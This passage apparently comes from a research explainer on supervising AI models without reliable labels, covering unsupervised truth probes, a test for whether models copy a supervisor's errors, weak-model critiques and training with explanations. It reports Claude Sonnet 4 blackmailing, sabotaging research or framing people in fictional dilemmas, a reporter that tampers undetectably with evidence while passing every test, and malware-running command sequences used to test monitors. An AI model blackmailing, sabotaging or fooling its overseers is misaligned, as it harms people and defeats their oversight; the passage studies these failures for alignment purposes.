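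Unbalanced training data also hurt performance. Ctrl-Z, the most realistic dataset, contains sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, and only with the larger Llama model, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller model it reached 0.67. The probe never used these training sequences, so their balance could not affect it.

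The 0.87 may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognizing the weaker model's style. The results on math problems were less discouraging. Two kinds of unsupervised probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, though they did much worse when every solution was right.

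The last test mixed math solutions with opinions on political questions that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the truth scores came from the math solutions. The ideal is close to 100%, and a method whose scores are spread the same way on both kinds of statement gets 50%. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the math solutions well. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

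The researchers tried two ways to improve the results, and each helped only sometimes. The first was to combine methods, so that unlabeled data from the hard task would show which distinctions the model makes and labeled easy examples would rule out the irrelevant ones. The second was ensembling, which pools the scores of 128 or 256 probes in case some of them track the truth. Some ensembles were not misled by political leaning on LIAR, but the same kind of ensemble was misled by toxicity on the news comments.

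Even in these results, the unsupervised probes had some help from the gold labels. Unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of a probe's direction means "true", so the researchers chose whichever end scored better against those labels. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might do better or worse.

Canavan and colleagues stress that these failures could go unnoticed, because people would use such methods where they have no gold labels. Without those labels, a model that sorts statements by political leaning may look just like one that sorts them by truth.

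### A test with five conditions

An overseer who can check a few hundred items can run a simple test that combines the controls from these studies. Canavan and colleagues used no demonstrations, random labels and gold labels. Burns and colleagues compared a supervisor's labels with gold ones, and Lu and colleagues flipped the labels.

The overseer collects items from the real task, records the ordinary supervisor's labels and pays for careful gold labels. The overseer uses some items as demonstrations and the rest as the test set. The model answers the test items without demonstrations and with each of four prompts that differ only in their demonstration labels. The test needs several draws of demonstrations because a single prompt may score well by chance.

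Here are made-up accuracies for five models on a balanced two-class task, with a supervisor who is right 80% of the time:

| Model | None | Random | Supervisor | Gold | Flipped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 88% | 88% | 89% | 85% | Demonstrations show what the task is, and their labels hardly matter |
| B | 60% | 72% | 88% | 89% | 30% | The model learns from the labels and corrects most of the supervisor's errors |
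| C | 60% | 72% | 80% | 89% | 15% | The model learns from the labels, probably including the errors |
| D | 88% | 88% | 88% | 89% | 86% | The model can already do the task |
| E | 51% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 50% | The model can't do the task with these prompts |

Models A and B do equally well with the supervisor's labels, but for different reasons. Model A would still score 88% with a much worse supervisor, and it would probably also ignore the website's rule about endings. Model B learns its rule from the labels, so it could learn a deliberate redefinition. But its low score with flipped labels suggests it may also copy a supervisor's errors if they are consistent enough.

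It would be most worrying if the model scored lower with the supervisor's labels than with random labels. That would mean the supervisor's labels mislead the model more than labels with no information.

To confirm that model C is copying, the overseer looks at the items the supervisor got wrong. Suppose the supervisor made 80 errors on 400 test items. With gold demonstrations, model C repeats 10 of them, presumably because those items are hard. With the supervisor's demonstrations, it repeats 50, so the supervisor's labels caused the extra 40. The overseer should also score long and short items separately, and do the same for any other feature that might be linked to mistakes, because an average can hide errors concentrated in one kind of item.

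The number of supervisor errors limits how precisely the test can measure the repetition rate. With 80 errors, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. An audit of 100 items would contain only about 20 errors, which raises the standard error to 11 points. The test should also include as many demonstrations as the model will see in real use, since a model that ignores four wrong labels may follow 40.

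The same comparison works for fine-tuning, with the model before fine-tuning in place of the prompt without demonstrations. It takes more compute, because each set of labels needs its own training run.

None of this helps if the auditors share the supervisor's blind spot, because they would mark model C's copied errors as correct. One remedy is to find people who know the answer some other way, as the writer of a sarcastic review knows whether they liked the film. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the vault, in which a person tampers with the camera and then labels the video, knowing what a viewer would miss. They also explain that a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person could pass every such test and still give wrong answers when no person could understand the tampering.

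### Critiques instead of labels

A supervisor who can't give the right answer may still notice that something is missing. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem and might only suggest checking a condition. The strong model can reject that suggestion, whereas a student trained on a wrong label has no such option.

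When a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model served as critic for the 14-billion-parameter version, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a test with Qwen models on 60 competition math problems, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

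Some of this gain may come simply from trying again. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with first attempts, but did not test revision without a critique. They also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the IFEval score was 78% without critiques, 91% with ordinary critiques and 88% with these misleading ones. The content of the critique therefore seems to matter less on IFEval than the chance to revise.

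On GPQA, ordinary critiques raised the 16-attempt score from 84% to 90%, while misleading critiques left it at 83%. This score is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Anything that makes a model's answers more varied can therefore raise the score.

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would have after a helpful critique. The average IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The average score on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, and checking that requires gold answers. The experiments don't include a student trained on the same weak model's labels, so they don't show that critiques supervise better than labels.

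### Giving the reason as well as the example

A supervisor can also explain the rule behind the labels. The rule "We leave out reviews that reveal the ending" shows whether the label on the review that mentions the captain's drowning was a mistake. It also helps identify later mistakes, because a "negative" label on an enthusiastic review that doesn't reveal the ending conflicts with the rule.

The best evidence that explanations add something to examples comes from training models to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. It did something of this kind in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Fine-tuning it on responses in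 which the assistant also discussed its values and the reasons for its actions reduced the rate to about 3%.

All the demonstrations in both datasets showed acceptable behavior, so the difference came from what else the responses contained. A model trained only on the behavior could have learned any of many rules from it, some of which apply only to situations much like the examples. In a proposal called model spec midtraining, Anthropic similarly suggests that demonstrations underspecify the intended lesson, especially when it involves complex principles.

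Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result by training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, roughly the same result as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. These results depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

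*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026) reported that reasons also help smaller models generalize. Models with 4 billion parameters learned behaviors as simple as putting the final answer in a box while solving math problems, then had to apply them elsewhere.

These experiments compared good examples with and without reasons but did not mix in bad ones, so they don't show how well a stated principle protects a model from a supervisor's mistakes. A model can also learn what its supervisor's principles are without adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, the models in Kutasov and colleagues' study gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.
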